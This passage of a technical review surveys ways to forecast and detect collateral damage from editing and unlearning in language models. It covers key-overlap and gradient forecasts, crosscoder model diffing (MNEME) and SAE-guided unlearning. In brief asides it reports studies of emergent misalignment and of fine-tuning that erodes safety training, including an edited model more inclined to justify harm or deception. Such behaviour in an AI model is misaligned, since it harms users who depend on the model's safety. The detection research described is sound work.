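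The peak at zero became sharper with model size in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families. Hu and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a narrow peak and long tails, and concluded that larger models store facts with less overlap. Their plots support this conclusion, but kurtosis alone doesn't, because it stays the same when every $p$ is multiplied by ten and can rise when the extreme values become more extreme.

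One of the large values is between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, whose $p$ is above 0.95 in the first layer of four models and 1.00 in GPT-J. Editing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer makes the model give French for Bukovsky too. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also have a $p$ of 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning, but the names also end in the same characters, and by the first layer the model has done little to combine a name's last token with the rest. Spelling may therefore explain these cases, and editors usually work in later layers.

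The formula is exact only for the edited matrix, so $p$ remains a forecast of the damage to the answer.

### Crowded neighbourhoods

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared measures based on keys and gradients with actual damage. For each edit, they collected nearby facts that should change with it and nearby facts that should stay the same. They edited GPT-J with five methods. On average, the model went from right to wrong on 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same, with a range of 54% to 71% across methods.

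They computed three measures of each edit's neighbourhood before editing:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Key-space coupling | Cosine between the keys of the edited fact and a neighbour |
| Pre-trained entanglement | Cosine between their gradients, for the weights of the edited layer only |
| Local neighbourhood sensitivity | How tightly the keys of the facts to preserve cluster together |

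The third is the inverse of the keys' average squared distance from their mean,

$$\lambda = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert k_j - \bar{k}\rVert^2\right)^{-1},$$

so an average squared distance of 0.5 gives $\lambda = 2$, and 0.1 gives $\lambda = 10$. Huang and colleagues divided the edits into three equal groups by each measure and compared the groups.

Damage to facts that should stay the same rose most clearly with $\lambda$. It also rose with key-space coupling, but was more weakly related to gradient similarity. Gradient similarity tracked the desired changes for most methods, which agrees with what Qin and colleagues found on their two kinds of task.

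Since $\lambda$ is a single number for the whole neighbourhood, it can show which edits are risky but not which neighbouring facts they will damage. It also depends on the length of the keys, because halving every key multiplies $\lambda$ by four without changing any angle. Huang and colleagues warn that all these patterns are correlational, since they observed existing neighbourhoods and did not vary them experimentally.

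In one relevant experiment, researchers tested their own editing method on Llama 3. The method limits the size of each change, with a stricter limit when the edited key is close to a key that should be preserved. Removing the limit lowered two scores for preserved facts by 16.3 and 19.2 points. However, the experiment removed the whole limit, not just the part that depends on the keys, so larger edits in general could explain the drop.

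### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit it

All these forecasts require choosing a layer, and an obvious choice is the layer that stores the fact, which causal tracing tries to find. The researcher adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a layer brings back most of that probability, the layer carries information about the fact.

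ROME's usual layers came from averages of such results. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing an individual fact doesn't help in choosing where to edit it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

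ROME's average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also found no useful relation between tracing results and whether the edit left similar subjects alone, which is closer to a measure of collateral damage. The result held for other editing methods, for GPT2-XL and for a second dataset. Tracing helped slightly, explaining about 3% more of the variation, when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, a task designed to resemble tracing.

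They suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing would then show where the model carries a fact, but not necessarily where to change it. By the same reasoning, a successful edit at some layer doesn't prove that the fact was stored there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) raises this problem in its title.

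Tracing may still be useful for choosing the layer at which to measure similarity, but a developer can skip it and lose little accuracy. When Baser and colleagues computed CLaRE at every layer, using the last layer that tracing had identified as important gave a correlation within one percentage point of the best. Using the layer a third of the way through the model gave one within about 1.5 points.

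### Learning from past edits

Another approach is to record which examples earlier edits broke and train a forecaster on that record. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, did this for small corrections made by fine-tuning. In their main example, they corrected FLAN-T5's answer to a multiple-choice question about public relations. The model then wrongly said that two questions about losing weight quickly were not duplicates, a paraphrase question it had answered correctly before the edit.

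The logits suggest a connection between the two examples that is not otherwise obvious. On the public relations question, the correction lowered the logit of "not" by 3.38 and that of "duplicates" by 3.78. This made no difference there, because neither word was a plausible answer. About a tenth of the change carried over to the paraphrase question, where "not" fell by 0.26 and "duplicates" by 0.40. The two words had been almost tied, so this reversed their order.

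Jin and Ren derive this "logit-change transfer" from the same first-order expansion as before. Let $f(x)$ be the logits on example $x$, and let $\Theta(x_j, x_i)$ be the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the logits on $x_j$ and those on $x_i$. One training step of size $\eta$ on $x_i$, with loss $L$, changes the logits by

$$\Delta f(x_j) = -\eta\,\Theta(x_j, x_i)\,\nabla_f L, \qquad \Delta f(x_i) = -\eta\,\Theta(x_i, x_i)\,\nabla_f L.$$

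Eliminating the loss gives

$$\Delta f(x_j) = \Theta(x_j, x_i)\,\Theta(x_i, x_i)^{-1}\,\Delta f(x_i).$$

So the change on the corrected example predicts the change on any other. Computing $\Theta$ is difficult because it requires a separate backward pass for every word in a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000, at every position in the answer. Jin and Ren therefore trained a small approximation to it. They also trained a less interpretable forecaster, which turns each example into a vector and predicts forgetting directly from the inner product of two examples' vectors. Their baseline predicts that a correction will break the examples that past corrections broke most often.

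The table gives F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) multiplied by 100. Corrections broke only 1–10% of the examples. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights.

| Forecast | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5 Large, all weights | FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often forgotten before | 55.8 | 48.4 | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| Logit-change transfer, trained | 57.2 | 40.9 | 36.5 | 31.4 |
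| Inner product of trained vectors | 67.2 | 51.5 | 48.7 | 43.0 |

The logit forecast slightly beat the baseline on BART0 but did clearly worse on both T5 models, probably because the approximation is too simple for them. When Jin and Ren trained only the final layer that produces the logits, $\Theta$ was easy to compute and the untrained equation did well, scoring 69.6 on BART0 and 68.4 on FLAN-T5 Large. The forecast's weakness seems to come more from the approximation needed for larger edits than from the idea of transfer.

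The trained vectors did best throughout, but on T5 they beat the baseline by only 1.6 to 4.7 points. A forecaster could learn mainly which examples are easily forgotten there. This was even clearer when Jin and Ren tested BART0 on corrections from new tasks. The vectors scored 50.1 and the baseline 46.2, but the vectors' score fell to 34.9 without built-in information about how often each example had been forgotten.

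The forecasts were accurate enough to help reduce forgetting. During a series of corrections, BART0 lost 9.3% of its correct answers on earlier tasks. Mixing in random earlier examples reduced this to 5.8%, and using the trained vectors to choose the examples reduced it to 1.6%.

### A few patterns behind most forgetting

Jin and Ren (2024) studied ordinary fine-tuning on a larger scale in their follow-up, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*. They fine-tuned OLMo models separately on 85 tasks and measured how much log-perplexity rose on about 140,000 pretraining documents. The results form a grid $Z$ with a row for each task and a column for each document.

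They then approximated the grid with a few patterns, each the product of one number per task and one per document. With a single pattern, $z_{ij} \approx \alpha_i \beta_j$, every task damages the documents in the same proportions, and tasks differ only in how much damage they do. One pattern explained more than half of the variation, and three explained at least 69%. The patterns fit newer and more capable models less well. Three patterns explained over 88% of the variation in Pythia and MPT but about 65% in OLMo2.

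Similarity between task and document explained almost nothing in OLMo-1B:

| Measure of similarity | Rank correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Shared words, weighted by rarity | −0.035 |
| Text representations | 0.017 |
| Gradients of task and document | 0.052 |
| Document gradient and actual change in weights | −0.009 |

The last row is the most surprising because it uses the real edit and should estimate the damage to first order. Its failure suggests that a full fine-tuning run moves the weights too far for a first-order approximation to hold.

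These results look very different from those of Su and colleagues, who found that text distance had a strong effect in unlearning, but the tests differ. Fine-tuning teaches a new task instead of trying to remove knowledge of a subject, and few random web documents are close to any of the tasks. The correlations also mix weak and strong fine-tuning runs and use single documents, whose perplexity is noisier than the average over a set. They are a serious reason to doubt that similarity can predict damage to distant material, but they aren't evidence that it fails near a forget set.

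To forecast forgetting, Jin and Ren instead fine-tuned on a new task, measured the damage on 30 documents, and estimated the rest of that task's row in the grid from the patterns in earlier rows. On OLMo-7B, the typical error was 7.14, compared with 7.44 for a forecaster trained on text embeddings and 7.40 for one that simply added a task effect to a document effect. The gain was larger on MPT, where the error was 10.41, compared with 13.86 for the embedding forecaster. On OLMo-1B, all the methods had nearly the same error. Most of the predictable damage again came from fragile documents.

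### Cost and access

The methods differ in what a developer must have before making a forecast.

| Forecast | Record of past edits | Work for a new forecast |
|---|---|---|
| CLaRE | None | A forward pass through about a third of the model for each fact |
| Key overlap, $p$ | None | A forward pass for each fact, and $C$ from a collection of keys |
| GradSim | None | A forward and a backward pass for each fact |
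| Trained vectors | Many corrections, with the examples each one broke | One inner product for each stored example |
| Filling in the grid | Many fine-tuning runs, with damage on each document | At least part of the new run, then tests on 30 documents |

Every method except the trained vectors needs access to the model's activations or weights when making the forecast. Storage is the main obstacle for GradSim. A gradient is as large as the model, about 32 gigabytes per fact for Llama 3 8B, whereas CLaRE stores 16 kilobytes per fact. For the 11,427 facts that Baser and colleagues collected, the total is about 367 terabytes for GradSim and 187 megabytes for CLaRE. CLaRE was also about three times as fast as GradSim on Llama 3 8B and used about a third of the memory.

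Records of past edits take the most work to create. The OLMo grid needed 85 fine-tuning runs and about 12 million measurements of damage, although a company that regularly edits the same model could collect much of this data as it works. Jin and Ren also tested a version that measures the 30 documents after the first tenth of the new run, which takes less compute but is somewhat less accurate.

An SAE forecast needs the same forward passes as CLaRE plus a trained dictionary, so CLaRE is its closest competitor.

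## Comparing the model before and after a trial edit

A developer who doesn't trust a forecast can edit a copy of the model and see what changes. Developers usually run benchmarks on the copy, but a benchmark can only find damage in the subjects it covers. Comparing the features of the two models might also reveal damage that nobody thought to test for. This comparison detects damage after the edit instead of forecasting it, but a developer can still do it before releasing the edited model.

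### How MNEME works

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, developed a method of this kind, MNEME. It starts by training a crosscoder, which is an SAE that covers two models at once. The same text goes through the original model and the edited copy, and the crosscoder turns their two activations at layer 14 into a single list of feature strengths, $z$. A separate decoder for each model then reconstructs that model's activation from the shared list:

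$$\hat{x}_{orig} = z D_{orig}, \qquad \hat{x}_{edit} = z D_{edit}.$$

Each feature has one strength on a token but two decoder directions, one for each model. If the edit has weakened a feature, its direction should be shorter in the edited model. Kassem and colleagues trained each crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text or chatbot conversations, so they didn't need the texts used for the edit. The crosscoders had roughly 100,000 features or more.

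MNEME then sorts the features into weakened, strengthened and unchanged. For each model, it removes feature $j$ from the reconstruction and finds how much of the feature's direction $d_j$ best fills the gap:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \lVert x - \hat{x}_{-j} - \beta d_j \rVert^2.$$

A smaller coefficient in the edited model means that the feature has weakened. In the unlearning test, Kassem and colleagues instead compared the lengths of the decoder directions, because these already separated the features well.

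Finally, a language model describes each feature and reduces the description to a label such as "chemistry" or "religion". MNEME matches the labels to the closest subjects in a benchmark and lists those subjects as the ones where the edit is likely to do damage. The descriptions are imperfect. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the description method that MNEME adapts, and reported typical scores of 0.70 to 0.83 for recognising a feature's texts from its description.

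### Three tests

In the first test, Kassem and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from three models and checked whether MNEME identified the MMLU subjects on which the models did worse.

The second test was on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task starts to misbehave elsewhere. A Qwen model trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to about 4.7% of unrelated prompts. MNEME had to identify the subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the model's performance had dropped, and find strengthened features whose descriptions matched the harmful behaviour.

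The third test looked for such features in Llama-2-7B-Chat after two kinds of fine-tuning that weaken its safety training without using explicitly harmful text. One used ten examples that teach absolute obedience, and the other used Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers.

One baseline picked at random, and the other asked GPT-4o to guess the side effects from the subject of the fine-tuning.

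| Edit and target | Model | MNEME, % | GPT-4o, % | Random, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, MMLU subjects | Llama-3.2-3B | 96 | 47 | 47 |
| Unlearning, MMLU subjects | Zephyr-7B | 88 or 98 | 41 | 47 |
| Unlearning, MMLU subjects | Llama-3-8B | 92 | 45 | 47 |
| Insecure code, MMLU-Pro subjects | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 92.2 or 63.0 | 46.2 | 50.0 |
| Insecure code, harmful features | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 68.2 | 27.9 | 49.7 |
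| Obedience examples, harmful features | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82.2 | 37.1 | 48.7 |
| Alpaca, harmful features | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 92.9 | 94.1 | 49.9 |

### Problems with the scores

Two cells have two values because the paper is inconsistent. For Zephyr, the chart gives 88% and the text gives 98%. The chart's figure is more plausible. A score of 98% from a single run would require at least 40 damaged subjects, but the tenth-largest drop in Zephyr was only 2.8 points. Eight subjects lost three points or more, and finding seven of those eight would give 88%.

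For MMLU-Pro, the paper reports an accuracy of 92.2% and a recall of 63.0%, although its formula makes these the same quantity. The lower figure fits the rest of the row better. Combined with the reported precision of 91.5%, it gives an F1 score of about 75%, close to the paper's 74.0%, whereas 92.2% would give about 92%. If 63.0% is right, MNEME's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 46 points to 17. The abstract and introduction also give figures of up to 95%, 85% and 50% for the three tests, which match none of the detailed results.

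A bigger problem is that the formula Kassem and colleagues use for accuracy actually measures recall, so a list of all 57 MMLU subjects would score 100%. For the unlearning test, they don't report precision, how many subjects MNEME named, or how large a drop counted as damage. With so many features, the weakened ones could cover most of the benchmark even if they were a small fraction of the total.

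The MMLU-Pro test has a related flaw. Even the random baseline has a precision of 100%, which random guesses can't reliably achieve unless every candidate subject counted as damaged. In that case, naming every subject would have been a perfect answer.

GPT-4o did slightly better than MNEME on Alpaca without seeing either model. Kassem and colleagues suggest that it probably inferred that such training can erase safety behaviour. MNEME needed the edited model, so only GPT-4o's guess was a real forecast. GPT-4o scored much lower on the other tests, but recall penalises short lists, so its low scores don't mean its guesses were wrong.

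Even a perfect score on the unlearning test wouldn't show that MNEME is useful in practice, because the correct answers came from running MMLU on both models. A developer who has done that already knows which scores fell and by how much. In Llama-3-8B, for example, accuracy in professional medicine fell from 74.6% to 25.7%, twice the drop in virology. MNEME would be most useful for finding damage that existing benchmarks don't cover, but these tests didn't measure that.

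Kassem and colleagues also describe the links between features and damage as correlational. In the abstract of an earlier version, they reported that retraining on texts with high feature activations partly reversed the side effects. This would have been better evidence that the features matter, but the published abstract omits it.

### False differences between models

A crosscoder can also show a difference where there is none. The original training method used a penalty of

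$$\sum_j z_j\left(\lVert d_j^{orig} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{edit} \rVert\right)$$

to keep few features active. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which this penalty misleads. In "complete shrinkage", a feature contributes only a little to one model, and the penalty pushes its direction there to zero. An ability that an edit had merely weakened would then look lost.

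In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder splits a shared feature into two, each with a direction in only one model. The penalty for the pair is $z(\lVert d^{orig} \rVert + 0) + z(0 + \lVert d^{edit} \rVert)$, the same as for one shared feature, so the penalty does not discourage the split. To a developer, the feature would appear to be missing from the edited model even though the model still represents it.

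Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling, the source of MNEME's coefficients, to detect these errors. Suppose a feature with direction $d$ seems to exist only in the original model. To check, find the multiple of the feature that best fits the edited model's activations $h_i$ across many tokens:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta z_i d - h_i \rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i z_i\,(d \cdot h_i)}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_i z_i^2}.$$

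Dividing this by the same quantity for the original model gives the fraction of the feature's strength that remains. For example, suppose the direction $d$ has length 1 and the feature has strengths 1 and 2 on two tokens. If the original activations have components of 1 and 2 along $d$, then $\beta = (1 + 4)/5 = 1$. If the edited activations have components of 0.2 and 0.6, then $\beta = (0.2 + 1.2)/5 = 0.28$. The edit has weakened the feature to about 28% of its former strength.

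When Minder and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B with its chat version, most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model failed this kind of check. They switched to BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active across a batch of texts and doesn't penalise the length of their directions. This discourages splitting a shared feature, because the two copies use up two places instead of one. With this change, differences in length became a useful sign of which features were specific to the chat model. Adding the more chat-specific half of the selected features to the base model's activations closed 50% of the gap between the two models' outputs on the first nine tokens of a reply, while adding the other half closed 6%.

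MNEME uses BatchTopK, so it should avoid most of these errors. But a search for lost abilities depends on features that disappear, and Minder and colleagues left these largely unexplored, concentrating on features that appear in the chat model. They also found that, over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it captured. Comparing lengths misses features that change only in direction, so *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also compares the angle between a feature's two directions.

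Small edits are even harder for a crosscoder to capture, because representing a rare change barely lowers its training loss, and it tends to use its active features for what the models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tried to fix this by reserving most features for differences and adding a training term that rewards predicting the change in activations. They tested the method on ten models with a known narrow change, such as a false belief about baking, and counted it as successful on a model if steering with a recovered feature produced the expected behaviour. It succeeded on all ten, while ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, the type MNEME uses, succeeded on no more than five. None of the ten edits was unlearning, so it is unclear how well the method finds lost knowledge.

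They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative lengths of the reserved features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means no difference, so the method didn't show false changes. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, uses a similar control. It accepts a result only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many condition-specific features as one trained where no systematic difference exists. This control would make MNEME's results easier to trust.

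### Comparing what the models write

Another option is to compare the two models' answers directly, without a crosscoder. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) gave both models the same prompts, sorted into 200 groups. For each group, GPT-5 compared about 20 pairs of answers and described a possible difference between the models. Another language model then used that description to predict which model had written new answers, and the researchers kept only the differences that passed a statistical test.

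They used this method on Llama 3 8B after ten ROME edits, one of which gave Tirana, Albania, as the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died. About 91 of the 200 proposed differences passed. The edited model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus or the USSR, and described entertainers as political figures. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test of its yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change.

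The results were weaker for a Llama 2 model that other researchers had edited to forget Harry Potter. About ten differences passed, mostly because the edited model gave vaguer and less accurate answers about people and other named subjects. When Pope and colleagues repeated the test with two other judge models, only one or two differences passed. The method cost about nine cents per proposed difference, or $18 for all 200.

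*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares a similar method with one that runs both models' answers through a separate model with an SAE. The two were about equally good at finding differences that held up on new prompts. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, only the method without an SAE detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. For a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female, both methods missed the assumption but found an unintended side effect: answers had become shorter and less detailed.

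This is a fair reason to try the simpler method first, although Kempf and colleagues ran the SAE only on the finished answers, not on the edited model's activations. Neither method can find a change that never appears in the answers, and they had no way to measure how many real differences both methods missed. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses somewhat more information than the finished answers by comparing the models' scores for every possible next token. It describes some earlier methods, including crosscoders, as computationally prohibitive.

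### When a trial edit is worth its cost

It is usually worth trying a single planned edit on a copy of the model. The unlearning method RMU, for example, updates only three layers, so a trial takes little compute. The developer can also release the tested copy itself, so variation between random seeds doesn't matter. Forecasts are more useful for narrowing down dozens of candidate edits before trying the best few.

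Once the edited copy exists, a broad benchmark scored by subject, such as MMLU, should come first. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so at roughly 300 tokens each, running it on both models takes about 8 million tokens. MNEME runs 200 million tokens through each model, about 50 times as many in total, and then has to train the crosscoder. Describing the features is cheap by comparison. At the prices in *Semantic Regexes* (2025), describing 100,000 features costs about $20 with GPT-4o-mini and at most $350 with GPT-4o. Refining each description over several rounds would cost about $600 with GPT-4o-mini, based on the figures in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026).

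Benchmarks miss some damage, such as the knowledge holes that Ko and colleagues found. But writing new questions about topics close to the forget set, or comparing the original and edited models' answers, can reveal much of it with less work than using a crosscoder.

A crosscoder makes more sense when the developer plans to train the edited model further. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves that an unlearned model and one retrained without the forget set can give the same outputs while encoding different features, and that a single further training step on their output layers can then make them disagree. Output tests run straight after the edit could miss this problem. Across eight unlearning methods, the mismatch in features predicted how far the unlearned models would depart from the retrained ones during later training.

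## Using features to choose a less damaging edit

If features show what an edit will damage, a developer should be able to use them to choose a less damaging one. Chalnev and colleagues used a learned map to do this for steering vectors, with some success. Most other attempts concern unlearning, where the developer needs features that matter for the forget set and little else.

### Clamping biology features

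Farrell and colleagues first tested feature 9163 in Gemma-2B, the biology feature described earlier, on a hazardous-biology question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats. Ablating the feature left the probability of the right answer above 0.99, and clamping it to −5 changed little. When they clamped it to about −20, the model chose a wrong answer with the same confidence. Accuracy on unrelated subjects held steady at clamp values down to −30.

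Ablation removes only what the feature itself adds, and the rest of the activation presumably still carries enough information to answer the question. A negative clamp goes further. If the feature has strength $f$ and decoder direction $d$, a clamp to $-c$ changes the activation to

$$h' = h - (f + c)\,d.$$

With $f = 5$ and $c = 20$, the edit removes the feature's contribution of 5 and also pushes the model by 20 in the opposite direction. Most of this edit is steering, so it disturbs other features whose directions overlap with $d$.

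The choice of feature mattered. When Farrell and colleagues clamped random features that were active on the same question, some had no effect on the answer and others changed it only with large side effects.

One feature affects only some of the hazardous questions, so they also clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in Gemma-2-2B. At similar levels of forgetting, this reduced accuracy on questions about history, geography, computer science and ageing more than RMU did, but raised the loss on ordinary web text less. They concluded that either the dictionaries or the interventions would have to improve before SAEs could compete with fine-tuning.

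### Separating shared features from the rest

To avoid shared features, a selection rule compares each feature's activity on the forget set with its activity on retained text. The published rules do this differently:

- Farrell and colleagues drop features that are active on more than about 1% of retained tokens, then rank the rest by how often they are active on the forget set.
- Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, average the squared strength on each set. They drop features with a low ratio of forget-set to retained average, then rank the rest by the forget-set average.
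- Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, shortlist the features with the most extra active tokens on the forget set, then drop those with a low ratio of total strengths.
- Hatua and colleagues subtract the average strength on retained text from the average strength on the forget set.

As an invented example, take 1,000 tokens of each kind of text and three features.

| Active tokens × strength | A: disease transmission | B: cells | C: a rare toxin |
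|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 100 × 3 | 200 × 2 | 5 × 15 |
| Retained text | 5 × 3 | 50 × 2 | 1 × 1 |

Suppose the ratios must be at least 10, the shortlist has room for two features, and the edit will use only one.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | 10% of tokens | Dropped, active on 5% of retained tokens | 0.5% of tokens | A |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 0.90 | Dropped, ratio 4 | 1.13 | C |
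| Ashuach and colleagues | 95 extra tokens, ratio 20 | 150 extra tokens, dropped for ratio 4 | 4 extra tokens, not shortlisted | A |
| Hatua and colleagues | 0.285 | 0.300 | 0.074 | B |

Subtraction selects the cell feature, which the model also needs for harmless biology, because it is active so often on the forget set that its use elsewhere barely lowers its score. Squaring favours the toxin feature, which activates very strongly but on only five tokens.

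Muhamed and colleagues use Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a loss is to a parameter, to justify squaring the feature activations. The loss is the SAE's reconstruction error, $\lVert e \rVert^2$. Its gradient with respect to the decoder direction of feature $j$, whose activation is $f_j$, is $-2 f_j e$, which has squared length $4 f_j^2 \lVert e \rVert^2$. If the errors are about equally large on all tokens, the average squared length is roughly proportional to the mean of $f_j^2$. That mean therefore measures how much the feature matters to the reconstruction. Using it to measure how much the feature matters to the model's answers requires further assumptions, and Hoang and colleagues found in experiments that features with similar activity can have very different effects.

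The choice of retained text can matter more than the formula. Farrell et al. and Muhamed et al. used Wikipedia articles. Suppose the retained text in the example were harmless virology instead, and feature A were active on 80 of its 1,000 tokens (8%). Both ratios would fall from 20 to 1.25, and the first three rules would all reject feature A. Measuring activity only on Wikipedia doesn't show that the model needs feature A for harmless virology, and RMU had the same problem.

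Another option is to train the dictionary to separate text about the edit's target from other text. In *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026), the features of an ordinary SAE barely distinguished texts about a target author from background texts. Adding a training term that rewards separation raised the average selectivity of the five best features from 1.9 to 4.0, and a further version of the method reached 24.5. Higher selectivity makes the features easier to choose, but clamping a highly selective feature can still have side effects.

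### Acting only on some inputs

An edit can also do less damage because it triggers less often. If an edit triggers on a share $q$ of harmless questions and lowers accuracy on those by an average of $L$ points, the overall loss is $qL$ points. Better features should reduce $L$, while a stricter trigger reduces $q$ even if the features are poor.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) tests two stricter triggers at layer 7 of the base version of Gemma-2-2B. Both use features that are often active on hazardous biology and almost never on harmless biology. The first method, Clamp Prime, clamps these features only when their strength exceeds a threshold slightly above zero. The second, Refusal Clamp, uses them only as a detector. When one exceeds the threshold, the method clamps a different feature, labelled as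 related to refusal, to a large negative value.

| Accuracy, % | Hazardous biology | Four MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 |

Both clamps removed slightly more hazardous knowledge than RMU but did more damage elsewhere. Refusal Clamp removed the most hazardous knowledge even though the feature it changes isn't about biology, so the biology features can contribute to removal just by detecting the topic. The scores cover only the four MMLU subjects that Farrell and colleagues used, so they don't show how much harmless biology knowledge survived. The comparison is also uneven because RMU used only Wikipedia as its retained text.

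Muhamed and colleagues' method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), applies the trigger to the whole input. It calculates the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active, and compares this share with a threshold that 95% of retained passages stay below. If the share exceeds the threshold, DSG clamps all the selected features on every token; otherwise, it leaves the model unchanged.

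They tested DSG at layer 3 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, using only questions that the original model answered correctly for every ordering of the answer options. For each method, the table shows the setting that caused the most forgetting while keeping at least 99% accuracy on the retained questions.

| | Hazardous biology, % | Retained MMLU questions, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 7.36 |
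| Farrell and colleagues' clamping | 59.2 | 99.0 | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 | 7.21 |
| DSG | 29.6 | 99.3 | 7.78 |

The 99% rule allowed a method to lose only about three of the 305 retained questions, which ruled out RMU's stronger settings. But DSG also did better than the other methods at lower levels of retained accuracy, down to 95%, the lowest level plotted.

Its ablations help separate the two explanations. Without the trigger, accuracy on hazardous questions averaged 8% lower with DSG's selected features than with Farrell and colleagues' at the same clamp strengths, and MMLU scores were similar, so selection helped somewhat. But strong clamps also lowered MMLU accuracy unless the trigger was used, in which case it stayed above 99% and the model forgot at least as much.

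The trigger could also make up for a looser selection of features. In another test, Muhamed and colleagues chose 20 features by searching their written labels for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity" instead of using the forget set. With a tuned threshold, this still beat RMU and Farrell and colleagues' method. Most of DSG's advantage in retained accuracy therefore seems to come from leaving most inputs alone. A text classifier that blocks questions about bioweapons would have the same advantage without needing an SAE.

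A trigger protects distant subjects much better than close ones. Suppose the edit lowers accuracy by 40 points on the questions that trigger it. If 5% of history questions and 90% of virology questions do, accuracy falls by 2 points in history and 36 in virology. The retained subjects in DSG's main biology test did not include virology or general biology. After the edit, the model still correctly answered every retained question in history, geography and computer science. It lost only about two questions, in human ageing, the retained subject closest to biology.

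### Writing the edit into the weights

Anyone with access to the weights can remove a clamp. Three methods instead use features to guide a permanent change.

SAE-guided subspace projection unlearning (SSPU), from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, modifies RMU. It selects the features most related to the forget set by Muhamed and colleagues' rule and a second group with the least activity on it. SSPU first projects RMU's random target vector onto the space spanned by the least active features. It also penalises weight changes outside the space $U$ spanned by the related features:

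$$\mathcal{L}_{reg} = \sum_p \lVert (I - UU^{\top})(p - p_0) \rVert^2,$$

where $p$ is a trained weight matrix and $p_0$ its original value. The penalty limits the change to related directions, but other abilities can use those directions too. Wang and colleagues describe the two spaces as orthogonal, but they make the vectors perpendicular only within each group, so the spaces can overlap.

They removed cyberattack knowledge from the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B.

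| Accuracy, % | Hazardous cyber | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.6 | 56.8 | 49.2 | 43.8 |
| Steering with one cybersecurity feature | 29.9 | 35.8 | 0 | 0 |
| RMU | 27.1 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 39.8 |
| SSPU | 23.9 | 55.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 |

RMU left accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge test at most about two points above the 25% expected by chance, so SSPU's lead in forgetting is small. The more useful gain is on GSM8K, where SSPU lost 1.7 points and RMU lost 4.0. SSPU changes RMU's target and also restricts how the weights can change. Without a comparison that uses random subspaces, it is unclear whether the gain comes from the chosen features or would come from any constraint.

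Ashuach and colleagues' method, CRISP, uses LoRA training to lower the selected features' strengths on hazardous text. Two other loss terms keep the model's activations close to their original values on retained text and on 20 sentences about the target field. Its biology test is more demanding than the previous ones because it measures how much high school and college biology the model still knows.

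| Accuracy, % | Llama-3.1-8B, hazardous | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Gemma-2-2B, hazardous | Gemma-2-2B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 55.3 | 55.3 |
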